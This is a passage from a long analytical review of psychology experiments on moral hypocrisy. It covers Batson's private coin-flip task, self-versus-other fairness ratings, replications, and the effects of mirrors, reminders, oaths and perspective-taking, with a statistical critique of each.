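People who felt superior were less likely to take the short task openly. In two of the studies, this was especially true of people who said being moral was important to who they were, though the effect was weak in the first study. Feeling superior made no difference to how much people cheated once they had used the randomiser. The results fit the idea that people use the coin to support a flattering view of themselves, and that this view does not depend on obeying the coin.

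The researchers treat the first choice as public and the use of the randomiser as private. Their manipulation changed participants' self-regard, but the result is hard to interpret because the researchers could see the behaviour that changed. Online workers depend on their approval ratings, and someone who has just been told how moral she is may want the researchers to keep thinking so.

In the two studies where participants had to find their own coins, 68% and 69% of those who used one took the short task, for an *h* of just under 0.4. In the study with a computerised randomiser, the share was 88%, for an *h* of 0.76, even though the possibility that a computer keeps a record should discourage cheating. The share was probably higher because different people used the randomiser. It attracted 72% of participants, compared with 46% and 40% for the coin, and perhaps drew in people who would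 otherwise have taken the short task without pretending to be fair. Across the three studies, between 77% and 85% of all participants ended up with the short task, so an easier way to look fair did not help their partners.

*Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* (2018) reports two experiments that changed the audience instead. Dictators divided a sum whose size only they knew, and they could lie about it. A dictator with 14 units could say she had eight, hand over four, and keep ten while appearing to split the money equally. The researchers distinguished "prosocials", who care about equality and joint gains, from "proselfs", who mostly want to do well for themselves.

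In the first experiment, with 147 participants, proselfs lied in 85% of rounds when the recipients would never learn the truth and in 57% when the recipients would learn it later. Prosocials lied in about 40% of rounds either way. In the second experiment, held online with 445 participants, some participants knew that an outside reviewer would rank their offers. Proselfs made seemingly fair offers most often when the reviewer would see the offers but not the real sums, and least often when the reviewer would see everything. *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* concludes that proselfs cared about their social image.

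That is strong evidence of impression management in self-interested people. They had to enter a false number, which leaves little room for confusion about the facts, and they did so more often when the lie would work. But they still lied in more than half of the rounds in which they knew the recipients would find out. The researchers suggest that these participants wanted more money but didn't want to be openly unfair, even temporarily. They may also not have minded much if an anonymous stranger found them out after the experiment. We can't tell which explanation is right because, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiments did not manipulate self-image.

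There is also evidence that a hypocrite doesn't need to be convincing. *On why hypocrisy thrives* (Lonnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz, 2015) describes bargaining games in which players could blame an unfair offer on a coin flip, and other players could punish them for the offer. In three of the four studies, the punishment did not depend on whether anyone could verify the flip, or even on whether the other players believed it had happened. The excuse apparently created enough doubt to protect the person who used it.

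This weakens Trivers's argument that deceivers benefit from believing their own story. If others are lenient with people who offer an implausible excuse, those people gain less from believing it themselves. Self-deception would then mainly protect a person's conscience, which is the benefit Batson emphasises.

### Comparing the accounts

The behaviour that the hidden observers recorded tests these accounts better than the ratings do, because each way of cheating on the coin flip is easy to explain on some accounts and hard on others.

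| Account | Ignored a lost toss (5 people) | Rigged the toss (7 people) | Invented a toss (4 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperceiving the result | Unlikely with a labelled coin | Fits, if she decides that the first toss didn't count | Doesn't fit |
| Avoiding the comparison | Fits | Fits poorly, since tossing again suggests she noticed that losing mattered | Fits poorly |
| Impression management | Fits | Doesn't explain why she bothered to toss again | Fits |
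| Hoping to win, then rationalising | Fits | Fits, since she gets another chance to win | Doesn't fit, since she had no loss to rationalise |

We learn the least from the five people who ignored a lost toss, although they are what most of us would picture as cheats. The behavior of the other eleven suggests that the cheats didn't all have the same motive. Lin and Miller's account is the most natural one for people who tossed again, but it can't explain those who invented a toss. Impression management can explain the invented tosses but not the repeated ones. Any general claim that hypocrites do or don't deceive themselves is therefore probably false.

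The best way to find out whether people plan to cheat would be to offer a random half of participants a coin they can fudge and the rest a binding one, with the same stakes and the same reminder about fairness. In both groups, the stranger would be told only that a coin flip decided the outcome. Suppose 50% of the first group choose the coin and *h* is 0.8. If the cheats plan ahead, only about 10% of the second group should choose the coin, whereas about 50% should if they flip in good faith. (A principal who plans ahead should be just as reluctant to accept an ethical specification that she can't override.) Thirty people in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large. Repeating the experiment with a more valuable prize would show whether the stakes explain why the earlier studies disagree.

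That would still leave open whether people who avoid the binding coin know why they avoid it. Researchers could offer participants who used the other coin a reward for correctly recalling how it first landed. The reward would be worth more than the positive task, and participants would be guaranteed to keep that task whatever they said. People who knowingly cheated should collect the reward, while people who misperceived the result would get it wrong. People who had only avoided comparing their conduct with their standard would also correctly remember losing the toss, so to distinguish them from knowing cheats, researchers would need to make that comparison hard to avoid.

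## Do people judge their own unfairness more gently than others'?

The sixteen people whom hidden observers caught cheating on the coin flip rated their own conduct at an average of 5.56 out of 9. Nobody asked them to rate a stranger who had done the same thing, so we can't tell whether they judged themselves more gently than they would judge others or were tolerant of cheating in general.

Many psychologists use "moral hypocrisy" to mean the double standard, which Rai and Holyoak (2011) describe as applying different moral standards to essentially identical cases. Their example is President George W. Bush's decision to spare the White House aide Lewis Libby from prison. Libby had received the minimum sentence the law allowed, and critics pointed out that the same administration was pressing for mandatory minimum sentences nationwide. The technical labels for this double standard are inconsistent,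 and *Effects of the Presence and Behavior of In-Group and Out-Group Strangers* calls it "intrapersonal" rather than "interpersonal" hypocrisy.

Cheating on a coin flip is something a person does, while a double standard is a difference between two of her judgements, so either can occur without the other. A cheat who thinks that everyone cheats, and that it hardly matters, judges herself and strangers alike. Someone who openly takes the better task cheats nobody, but she has a double standard if she would resent a stranger for doing the same. (She might also want machines to hold other people to rules that she would not accept for herself.)

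### Four ratings of one act

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, measured the double standard in 2007 with a version of the task-assignment experiment. Participants could give themselves either a ten-minute job, a short survey and a photo hunt, or a 45-minute job of logic puzzles and tedious mental rotation, and a stranger would get the other one. They could also let a random procedure decide. According to Northeastern University (2007), about 88% took the easy job without using the random procedure, then rated how fairly they had acted. Other participants watched someone else make the same choice and rated that person's fairness.

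People who rated themselves averaged about 4 on a seven-point scale, and those who rated a stranger averaged about 3, according to rounded figures in Jones (2011). Two other groups first estimated how often various events happen, and the researchers told them they were "overestimators" or "underestimators". They then watched a person with the same or the opposite label take the easy job. Participants judged a person who shared their label at least as leniently as people judged themselves, and judged a person with the other label more harshly than an unlabelled stranger.

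The experiment had 76 participants, or about 19 for each of the four kinds of rating. With groups that small, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The finding about labels is especially uncertain because it depends on telling several small groups apart.

The people who rated themselves also differed slightly from those who rated a stranger. The 12% who behaved fairly had no unfair act of their own to rate, but the observers presumably included people like them, who may have been the strictest judges. Even if 12% of the observers gave the stranger the lowest possible rating of 1, the rest would have averaged about 3.3 to produce the overall mean of 3, so most of the one-point gap would remain.

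What the participants knew may matter more. A woman who takes the easy job knows whether she has a headache or an essay due that evening, while an observer doesn't know this about a stranger. She may be applying the same rule to what she believes are different cases. That would still be a bias if she never wondered whether the stranger had reasons too, but a milder one than believing the rule doesn't apply to her.

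A gap between the two ratings also doesn't show whether participants excused themselves or were too hard on the stranger. *Being good to look good*, a 2022 paper on people who care about their reputations, suggests why they might be too hard. Earlier studies found that people place more trust in those who condemn wrongdoing, so condemning a stranger is an easy way to appear moral, and people seem to do it out of habit even when they are anonymous. If so, the double standard would come from the same wish to appear moral as Batson's coin flips.

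The participants who showed this double standard had openly declined a fair procedure. In Batson's scheme, that is plain self-interest without much concern for appearances, and they rated their own fairness at a modest 4 on average, the middle of the scale. They would therefore not have counted as hypocrites in the coin experiment.

### Does leniency take thought?

Valdesolo and DeSteno next asked why people are more lenient with themselves. One possibility, as Begley explains in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, is that people instinctively protect their self-image, so their own misdeeds feel less bad to them. Or they might feel the same discomfort about an unfair act whoever commits it, then reason it away when the act is their own.

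To separate the two, the researchers repeated the experiment in 2008 and had some participants remember a string of digits while they rated the act. Remembering digits uses the same limited capacity as building an argument, but it should interfere much less with an immediate feeling. If leniency is a reflex, these participants should be as lenient as those with no digits to remember.

Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* reports that 85% of 42 participants took the short task for themselves, while 43 others watched strangers do so. People again rated their own choice as fairer than observers rated a stranger's, but when they had digits to remember, they judged themselves as severely as observers judged a stranger. The researchers concluded that people have a basic negative response to unfairness, including their own, which deliberate justification then softens (Northeastern University,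 2008).

The direction of the change supports them. Jones notes that participants under load judged themselves more harshly but did not judge strangers more gently. If harshness towards strangers were a calculated attempt to look good, remembering the digits should have interfered with that too, although it might not have disrupted a habit of condemning people. Distraction alone is also an unlikely explanation, because careless answers tend to drift towards the middle of a scale. If self-ratings started near the middle, as they had in 2007, carelessness would not have lowered them.

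However, the experiment was too small to show that the gap disappeared completely. About 36 people took the short task, so perhaps 18 of them rated themselves under load, compared with about 21 observers. Even if the two averages were identical, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.6 standard deviations either way. (Begley puts the total number of participants at 94, slightly more than the 85 in Live Science's account, which doesn't change the picture.)

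The result also doesn't settle the dispute over whether people justify their choices to themselves (self-deception) or to the experimenter (impression management). Thinking of a reason why one's choice was acceptable takes effort, but so does working out which answer will look acceptable on a form. Having to remember digits would hinder both, so the result shows only that leniency requires some thought.

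Discussing the study in *Working to Ignore Our Vice*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008) suspects that moral reflection sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes only strengthens people's rationalisations. He is unsure which tendency is stronger. If he is right, more time to think about the ethics of what they have done may make people better at excusing it.

### The same test with written scenarios

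*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* tested this explanation again in 2025 with three studies. In the first two, Chinese students read about everyday misdeeds and rated how acceptable each was. Each student imagined in some cases that they had done it themselves and in others that someone else had, with an unrelated task between the two sets of ratings. Some students memorised a string such as "f594jn8" before making their judgements. Others first completed a Stroop task, naming the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning, which is tiring because the word often names a different colour. In the second study, the researchers also showed some students unpleasant pictures to put them in a bad mood.

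The table shows how much more acceptable students found their own misdeeds than other people's.

| Condition | Study 1 (150 students) | Study 2, neutral mood | Study 2, bad mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy string to remember | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Hard string to remember | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| Tiring task first | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.41 |

In a neutral mood, the hard string eliminated the double standard both times, as Valdesolo and DeSteno would predict. In a bad mood, it had the opposite effect. The researchers had expected this because they think negative feelings prompt people to reason more carefully and so start justifying themselves again. But it is odd that, among students in the same bad mood, those remembering a hard string were more lenient with themselves than those remembering an easy one. If leniency depends on spare mental capacity, the hard string should have reduced it.

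The tiring task raises a similar problem, because fatigue should also weaken reasoning, yet it roughly doubled the gap in the first study. The researchers argue that a memory task removes people's capacity to make excuses, whereas fatigue removes the self-control that would otherwise keep them from doing so. That could be true, but the theory is hard to refute because it allows impaired thinking either to shrink or to widen the double standard.

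The effects are also surprisingly large. In Study 1, the hard string reduced the gap by about 1.5 standard deviations, although students who had to remember it rated its interference with their reading at only 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the easy string. Another laboratory should repeat the study before anyone relies on figures like these. The students were also excusing imaginary misdeeds, which may be easier than excusing real ones or may matter less to them.

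The third study did involve a choice, and its result fits the idea that justification takes effort. Students could assign a pleasant picture task and a maths task directly or use a random draw, which the researchers had rigged to always give the student the maths. Unlike with a private coin flip, the researchers could identify everyone who overrode the result. In a neutral mood, significantly fewer students overrode it when they had a hard string to remember. In a bad mood, the string made no detectable difference.

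### What the 2024 replication found

*Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated the 2007 experiment with many more people, after registering the plan. The first of its two experiments had 610 American participants, recruited online. They estimated the number of dots on a screen and were randomly labeled "overestimator" or "underestimator". Groups of four, each including both labels, then discussed their labels in a chat room. Either the participant or somebody else then decided who would do an easy eight-minute picture task and who would do twenty minutes of hard logic problems.

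The central finding about groups did not replicate. *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), reports that participants judged themselves, people who shared their trivial label and people with the other label to have acted equally fairly. This analysis excluded "altruists", who had taken the harder task themselves. Only participants who identified strongly with their label favoured those who shared it.

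The second experiment replaced the labels with political parties and had 606 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They judged members of the other party as less fair than their own, even though the task had nothing to do with politics. The strength of their affiliation made no significant difference. When the researchers combined the two experiments, people generally rated in-group members as fairer than out-group members.

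These results still support part of the original claim about groups, but they don't show that people are lenient towards themselves, because the political bias is a difference in how someone judges two other people. A Democrat who is harsher on Republicans than on other Democrats may judge herself exactly as she judges her own side, or more strictly.

The replication apparently did not retest the original experiment's simplest result, the gap between how people judged themselves and how they judged a stranger with no group label. APS describes ratings of oneself, in-group members and out-group members, but not of such a stranger, so it would be wrong to say that the replication refuted that gap.

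Still, the result for minimal groups counts against it indirectly. In the 2007 study, people judged someone with the opposite label even more harshly than an unlabelled stranger. If that order held, the gap between judgments of oneself and of the out-group should have been the easiest to find, but the larger experiment didn't find it. That experiment divided 610 people equally among three kinds of rating, which was enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, a third of the smallest difference the original could reliably detect.

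The procedures differed in ways that might explain this. Participants in 2024 had chatted with members of both groups, and it may be harder to condemn someone after a friendly conversation. The unfairness was also smaller, because the unlucky person lost twelve extra minutes instead of 35. But if either change is enough to remove the double standard, it isn't a very robust feature of how people judge unfairness.

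### A stricter rule, or the same rule applied loosely?

Some high estimates of hypocrisy don't answer this question, because they measure whether people do things they condemn in others, not whether they condemn those things less in themselves. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found at least some "hypocritical blame" in 97% of the people in their electric-shock experiment. They multiplied each person's probability of choosing the harmful option by how much she blamed someone else for choosing it, and added up the results. A person who sometimes chose the harmful option and blamed others for it would therefore score above zero even if she blamed herself just as much.

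*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes an earlier analysis of the same kind of task, which suggests that people do make some excuses for others. Participants blamed a stranger more when a harmful choice caused more pain and less when it brought in more money. They also weighed profit against pain in their own decisions. This suggests that they used the same kind of reasoning for themselves and for others, though it doesn't show that they were equally strict with both.

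If people endorsed a stricter rule for others, they should still apply it when they judge themselves and someone else side by side. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) tested this with good deeds done in public. In two of their studies, participants expected others to see their public good deeds as more principled and less concerned with reputation than another person's. In a fourth study, each participant judged both cases together, and the self-serving differences disappeared. We would expect this result if people have one standard and apply it loosely to themselves until the comparison becomes obvious. However, good deeds are not unfair acts, and some participants may only have wanted to avoid looking inconsistent. The students who rated written misdeeds did show a gap even though they judged both themselves and others, but they did an unrelated task in between, which the researchers included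 partly to hide the purpose of the study.

This resembles Batson's suggestion that cheats avoid comparing their conduct with their standards. People who never compare their own act with a stranger's don't have to notice that they have judged the two differently.

The direction of the bias may also depend on who the other person is. In *Moral Hypercrisy in Close Relationships*, Weiss and Burgmer (2021) question how common hypocrisy is, because people often cooperate spontaneously and go to great lengths to meet the needs of those they love. "Hypercrisy" means judging oneself more strictly than the other person, the reverse of the usual double standard. Most experiments on the double standard use strangers, so they can't support a claim about people in general.

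It is plausible, but not well established, that people sometimes rate their own unfair act more mildly than a stranger's when they judge the two separately. Two small experiments from one laboratory support this for real choices, and the 2025 studies support it for imagined ones, but the largest experiment on real choices found no gap, even when the other person was an out-group member. There is even less support for the claim that people sincerely hold others to a stricter rule than themselves. Evidence from mental load and side-by-side judgements suggests that people mostly apply the same rule to themselves and others, but are better at finding exceptions when they need one.

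## What makes people act as fairly as they claim to?

People find it hard to apply a looser rule to themselves when they judge themselves and a stranger side by side. If people who cheat also depend on not comparing their actions with the rule they accept, anything that makes them compare the two should lead them to act more fairly.

Psychologists had used mirrors for this purpose since the 1970s. In their 1972 theory of objective self-awareness, Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund proposed that people whose attention is on themselves notice where they fall short of their standards. They find this unpleasant, so they try to close the gap or think about something else. Ed Diener and Mark Wallbom (1976) had students take a timed test alone in a room. Of those who could see themselves in a mirror and hear a recording of their own voice, 7% kept working after the bell, compared with 71% of the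 others.

### A mirror and ten coin flips

In the second study of their 1999 paper, Batson's group put a mirror in the room where participants assigned the tasks. The mirror faced some participants and was turned to the wall for others. The researchers labeled it as belonging to a different study. Everyone had read the rule about equal chances.

When the mirror faced the wall, 85% of the people who flipped the coin gave themselves the positive task. When they could see themselves, 50% did, the share expected if they flipped honestly. Among people who didn't flip, the share fell from 85% to 62%. Defever notes that facing the mirror was the only condition in all of Batson's experiments in which hypocrisy disappeared.

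However, only 23 people flipped the coin, so the result compares five of the ten who faced the mirror with 11 of the 13 who didn't. If the mirror made no difference, Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives about a 17% chance of a gap at least this large, or 9% if we count only gaps in the predicted direction.

Looking at the two groups separately makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. Thirteen honest coin flips would produce 11 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so some people in the group without a mirror almost certainly cheated. The result for the ten who saw themselves is consistent with perfect honesty, but also with an *h* (the share of flippers who would cheat if they lost) as high as 0.63, because the 95% confidence interval for their win rate runs from 19% to 81%.

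The best argument that the mirror made people act more fairly relies on Batson's other experiments, in which 85–90% of people who flipped the coin took the positive task. If the true rate without a mirror is 85%, five or fewer of ten flippers would take it only about 1% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, which is close to what Defever later found, this would happen about 15% of the time.

The evidence about people who didn't flip is no stronger. Sie calls the drop from 85% to 62% significant, but it would pass the usual test only if each group had nearly 30 people. Groups that large seem unlikely if about half of the participants flipped as usual, because the experiment had only 23 flippers. The percentages would also fit 11 of 13 people and eight of 13, a difference of three people.

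Defever repeated the experiment with 161 students, using Batson's materials. The students sat in a booth with no mirror showing, one large mirror, or the large mirror and twelve tall ones around them. He suspected that a mirror makes people act more fairly because the face in it feels like somebody else watching, in which case thirteen mirrors should work better than one.

| Mirrors in the booth | Flipped the coin | Flippers who took the positive task |
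|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 55 (51%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| One | 33 of 51 (65%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| Thirteen | 20 of 55 (36%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The mirrors clearly did not make people honest. Of the 53 flippers who faced at least one mirror, 38 took the positive task, and honest flips would assign it to that many people less than once in 500 tries. It is harder to tell whether the mirrors helped a little, because Defever's students cheated less to begin with. His averages imply that about 37 of the 81 flippers lost and that 16 of those took the positive task anyway, for an *h* of about 0.43. Even if a mirror had stopped all the cheating, the share taking the positive task would have fallen only from 68% to 50%. A camera also recorded the flips, and students who noticed it may have felt watched with or without a mirror.

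Across the two experiments, 43 of the 63 flippers who faced a mirror took the positive task (68%), compared with 30 of the 41 who did not face one (73%). That difference is small enough to be chance. Mirrors may still affect other kinds of behaviour. In a conference poster, *I Came, I Saw, I Helped*, Lewis, Elmore and colleagues (2021) report that self-aware participants were more helpful even when the researchers reduced the pressure to please the experimenter. But the poster is too brief to outweigh Defever's result, and helping someone is different from accepting a lost coin flip.

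### Closing the gap from the other end

People who notice that their behaviour falls short of their standard can change the standard. In the third study of the 1999 paper, Batson's group kept the mirror but did not mention fairness before participants assigned the tasks. This time, participants who faced the mirror behaved less morally than those who couldn't see themselves, and their standards moved closer to their behaviour.

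Sie lists what people who faced the mirror but had not read the rule said was the most moral way to assign the tasks. Four said it was to take the positive task themselves, five said there was no morally right way, three chose a random method, and three chose giving the positive task to the other person. These answers add up to 15, but Sie puts the group at 14, so at least one number is wrong. Either way, more than half of the group gave an answer that left them free to take the positive task.

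In the original experiment, which had neither a mirror nor a stated rule, only one of 20 women said the most moral choice was to take the positive task. This is only weak evidence that the mirror led people to revise their standards, because a gap as large as the one between one in 20 and four in 14 would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

Defever's students had all read the rule, and few of them disputed it. Only two of the 161 said that taking the positive task themselves was the most moral choice, and another 13 said the decision wasn't morally relevant. Even among the 16 students who lost the coin flip and cheated, 13 endorsed the rule they had broken, saying that the most moral choice was to use a fair method or give the other person the positive task. The other three said the decision wasn't morally relevant.

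Reading a rule beforehand thus seems to strongly affect what people later call moral. It is less clear whether people in front of the mirror changed their standards. They were asked what was moral only after they chose, so nobody knows what they would have said before. Sie herself doubts that someone in this position owes the stranger an equal chance, and the five people who saw no morally right answer may have agreed with her from the start.

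If the result is real, Batson's mirror helped the stranger only when participants already had a definite standard to compare their behaviour with. Someone who sees herself after reading the rule must either act fairly or admit that she isn't being fair, but if she sees herself before anyone has mentioned a rule, she can first decide what she wants and then decide what fairness requires.

May sees people's fairer behavior in front of a mirror as a sign of moral integrity. The mirror makes them more likely to compare their conduct with their standards, and he asks why that would improve their behavior unless they cared about those standards.

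Batson can explain the same behaviour without assuming that people have integrity. A mirror makes it harder for someone to avoid comparing her behaviour with her standards, so if she only wants to believe that she is fair, she may have to act fairly to keep believing it. On this view, she is protecting her self-image and would have preferred not to face the mirror.

The third study fits Batson's view slightly better. Adopting a standard that permits what you have already done protects your good opinion of yourself, but it doesn't uphold a principle you held before. May could answer that people who didn't care about morality wouldn't bother to find a standard. Researchers could test the two views against each other by letting participants choose, before they assign the tasks, whether to sit facing the mirror. A person of integrity has no moral reason to avoid it, while someone who wants only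 a flattering view of herself should prefer not to face it, provided she foresees how it will affect her.

### Saying more about fairness

Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether flippers cheat because they are no longer thinking about the rule when the coin lands. They stated the importance of fairness on the form that participants used to assign the tasks. The share who flipped the coin rose to 83%, from about half in the earlier experiments, but 93% of the flippers took the positive task.

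The extra emphasis changed how participants assigned the tasks far more than it changed who got the positive one. At these rates, 83 out of 100 people would flip the coin, and about six of those would give the stranger the positive task. Without the emphasis, about 50 would flip and five would give it away.

The emphasis also made cheating more common. In the original experiment, about 20% of all participants lost the flip and took the positive task anyway. With the emphasis, 83% flipped and *h* was 0.86, so the share rose to about 36% (0.83 × 0.5 × 0.86). People who would otherwise have taken the positive task openly apparently flipped the coin first and then took it, which is worse if honesty matters as well as fairness.

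The percentages would fit 14 of 15 flippers taking the positive task. With so few people, the true *h* could be as low as 0.36, so the emphasis may have made some flippers more honest without this study detecting it. But if it had made everyone abide by the coin, it would have been extremely unlikely for 14 or more of the 15 to get the positive task.

A similar pattern appeared when participants learned that the other person would know who had assigned the tasks. Batson's 2008 review, *Moral Masquerades*, says that 90% of these participants flipped the coin, while Sie gives 80%. Of those who flipped, 89% took the positive task. Participants had good reason to be able to mention a coin, because the other person could now hold them responsible for the assignment. But the other person still couldn't see how the coin had landed, so ignoring the result added no risk.

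Accountability seems to help only if observers can see the part of the procedure where people cheat. A participant who knows that observers will see whether she flips a coin has a reason to flip it, but she can still ignore the result unless they see that too. Even then, people with enough to lose tend to avoid flipping a coin if they have the choice and can't fudge the result. Removing the opportunity to pretend can also expose selfishness rather than make people fairer, as it did among self-interested players in the dictator game.

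Some researchers have hoped that a hint of an audience would be enough, but the evidence is mixed. Defever cites studies in which images of eyes made people more cooperative in economic games and reduced littering and theft. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) combined the results of many such experiments and found no reliable effect of artificial eyes on generosity. People may react to images of eyes in some settings, but an image probably works less well than a person who could see the coin and tell others what happened.

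### Commandments and oaths

The most famous evidence that reminders make people honest comes from a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They had 229 people recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The participants then solved puzzles by finding numbers in a grid that added up to ten. Those who could tear out and keep their puzzles, and so exaggerate undetected, claimed to have solved 4.22 on average after recalling books and 2.77 after recalling the commandments. Participants whose answers the researchers could check solved about three, whichever list they had recalled.

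Mazar and her colleagues explained this with a theory of self-concept maintenance. People want the money, but they also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can excuse. Thinking about the commandments supposedly makes even small lies harder to excuse. This explanation is close to Batson's idea about mirrors and standards. The original gap was large enough to suggest an easy way to reduce cheating.

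Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people, using a preregistered plan and a procedure the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis combined 19 of the replications, with 4,674 people. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* solutions than people who had recalled books (95% confidence interval: 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). The largest reduction in that interval is about a sixteenth of the original reduction of 1.45.

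The replication is by far the strongest evidence about reminders, but it doesn't directly contradict Batson's result. The commandments don't say how to report a puzzle score, whereas Batson's participants read a rule about the choice they were about to make. Nothing in the puzzle experiment drew participants' attention to themselves, either. The money was also modest, since only two people in each study would receive $10 for every solution they claimed. The replication is good evidence that thinking about morality in general doesn't reduce cheating, but it didn't test whether a specific rule combined with self-awareness does.

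Fergey's (2012) undergraduate project, *Can we be primed against moral hypocrisy?*, tested an even subtler reminder before a version of Batson's task. Some participants unscrambled sentences containing moral words, which psychologists at the time thought could influence behaviour without people noticing. They were somewhat more likely than the others to give away the positive task, but the difference could easily be chance. Fergey also classed everyone who flipped the coin and took the positive task as a hypocrite, including people who had won the toss honestly, so this would be a poor measure of cheating even in a larger group.

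A promise commits people to more than a reminder does. A participant who reads that a coin flip is the fairest method has not agreed to anything, and even after flipping the coin she can tell herself that she never said she would accept the result. An oath removes this excuse if it names the specific behaviour.

In 2024, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a game and reported their income for tax, and could keep more by reporting less. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven had no clear effect, so the wording seems to matter.

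So many people took part that chance is an unlikely explanation for the best results, but most of those results also show how limited the benefit is. An effect of 8.5 points would be very valuable to a tax office, which could get it by adding a line to a form. But it is much smaller than the 35-point drop Batson reported for coin flippers in front of the mirror, though the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison. An oath also can't give someone who is willing to lie a strong reason to be honest, because breaking the oath is as easy to hide as the original lie.

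Researchers could test an oath in Batson's experiment by asking people who choose to flip the coin to sign a promise to accept the first toss. They would have to count everyone, including those who refused to sign, because people who planned to cheat might decide not to flip. Otherwise, honesty among the remaining flippers could rise only because the dishonest ones had dropped out, with no benefit to the stranger.

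### Thinking about the other person

Mirrors, rules and oaths direct people's attention to their own conduct. In 2003, Batson and his colleagues tested whether thinking about the other person would work better. Before assigning the tasks, some participants imagined how the other person felt. Others imagined how they would feel in that person's place, and the rest did neither.

Only 27% of the people who imagined the other participant's feelings and then didn't flip the coin took the positive task for themselves, compared with nine of the ten women who didn't flip in the original coin experiment. Imagining the other's feelings was one of the few changes that led people to give up the positive task openly instead of going through a fair-looking procedure first.

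These participants mostly gave the stranger the better task outright, which fits altruism better than moral integrity. Someone more committed to giving both people an equal chance should have flipped the coin and abided by it. The distinction can matter because sympathy tends to favour whoever we happen to be thinking about. In earlier work, Batson's group found that people who felt for one sick child were more willing to move her up a waiting list ahead of children with a stronger claim.

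Imagining oneself in the stranger's place helped less in this version of the experiment, even though the Golden Rule appears to recommend it. One possible reason is that both people began in the same position, with neither yet assigned to a task. A participant who imagined herself in the stranger's place would find that she wanted the positive task, which she already knew. The exercise may have reminded her of her own preference more than of the stranger's.

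The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with an unequal starting point. Participants learned that they would receive two raffle tickets for each correct answer while the other person would receive none. They could keep this arrangement or change it so that each person received one. Among participants asked to imagine themselves in the other person's place first, 83% gave up their advantage, compared with 38% of those given no such exercise.

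The sacrifice was about as large as in the coin experiment. Changing the arrangement meant giving up half the tickets for certain, while flipping a coin honestly meant a 50% chance of losing the task that earns them. So an unusually small sacrifice doesn't explain why people were so willing to be fair. Even if there were only a dozen or so people in each group, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

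The unequal starting point is a better explanation, because someone who imagines having no tickets while a stranger gets two can see at once what is unfair. There was also no coin, so participants couldn't keep the advantage and still look as though they had left the matter to chance. A useful experiment would combine an unequal starting point with a coin that people can flip in private. If imagining the other person's position creates a wish to be fair, people should abide by the coin, but if it only makes open selfishness uncomfortable, many should flip the coin and keep their two tickets even when they lose the flip.

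| Condition | Effect on appearance | Effect on conduct | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, with the rule stated first | No consistent change in flipping in Defever's experiment | Flippers taking the positive task fell from 85% to 50% in Batson's study, but Defever found no improvement | Weak: 23 flippers in the original, and a larger repetition failed |
| Mirror, without a stated rule | More people described taking the positive task as moral | Less moral action | Weak: the answers about morality come from about 14 people |
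| Importance of fairness on the form | Flipping rose to 83% | No clear benefit: 93% of flippers took the positive task | Moderate that it doesn't end cheating, weak on whether it reduces it |
| Other person knows who assigned the tasks | Flipping rose to 80% or 90%, depending on the account | No clear benefit: 89% of flippers took the positive task | Moderate that it doesn't end cheating, weak on whether it reduces it |
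| Recalling the Ten Commandments | No measure | No reduction in claimed puzzle solutions | Strong: 19 replications in the main analysis |
| Honesty oath | No measure | Ten of 21 oaths raised tax paid by 4.5 to 8.5 points | Strong for the tax game, indirect for coin flips |
| Imagining the other person's feelings | People gave without needing the coin | Only 27% of those who didn't flip took the positive task | Limited: one experiment |
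| Imagining oneself in a worse-off person's place | No coin to hide behind | 83% gave up an advantage, compared with 38% | Limited: one experiment, but a large difference |

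## How far can these findings be trusted?

Most of the remedies for cheating rest on one or two small experiments. There is more evidence for the basic finding, that most people who lose a private coin flip take the good task anyway. Repeated experiments found this, but Batson's group ran nearly all of them.

### A few dozen students in Kansas

Batson ran his experiments at the University of Kansas, with students as participants. The original ten flippers are too few to estimate *h*, the share of losers who cheat, precisely, so the case for a high rate depends on the repetitions. In the three groups without a mirror in view (the original ten, 13 in the mirror experiment and about 15 who read an extra line about fairness), 34 of the 38 flippers took the positive task, so some of them certainly cheated. If one rate of cheating applied to all three groups, *h* would lie between 0.50 and 0.94.

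When a laboratory repeats its own experiment, it rules out little besides chance, because the cover story, the wording of the instructions and the kind of student who signs up stay much the same. Outsiders also can't tell how many disappointing attempts went unpublished.

The stakes were also small, and perhaps people treat a $30 raffle as a game. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combines 558 experiments in which people could gain by being dishonest. Most of the earlier studies it reviews found that larger rewards either made little difference or led to more lying, so a bigger prize might have made Batson's participants cheat more. The first 80 participants were all women, but this matters little, since men's dishonest gains in the meta-analysis were only about four percentage points higher.

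The effect of the invented partner is harder to assess. A participant who doubted that the stranger existed could take the positive task without feeling that she was being unfair to anyone. But someone who suspects one deception may suspect others, such as a hidden camera, and behave better than usual. Gerlach and colleagues found less dishonesty in experiments that used deception than in those that didn't. The experiments also differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that suspicion is more likely to reduce cheating than to increase it.

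### Coin flips outside Kansas

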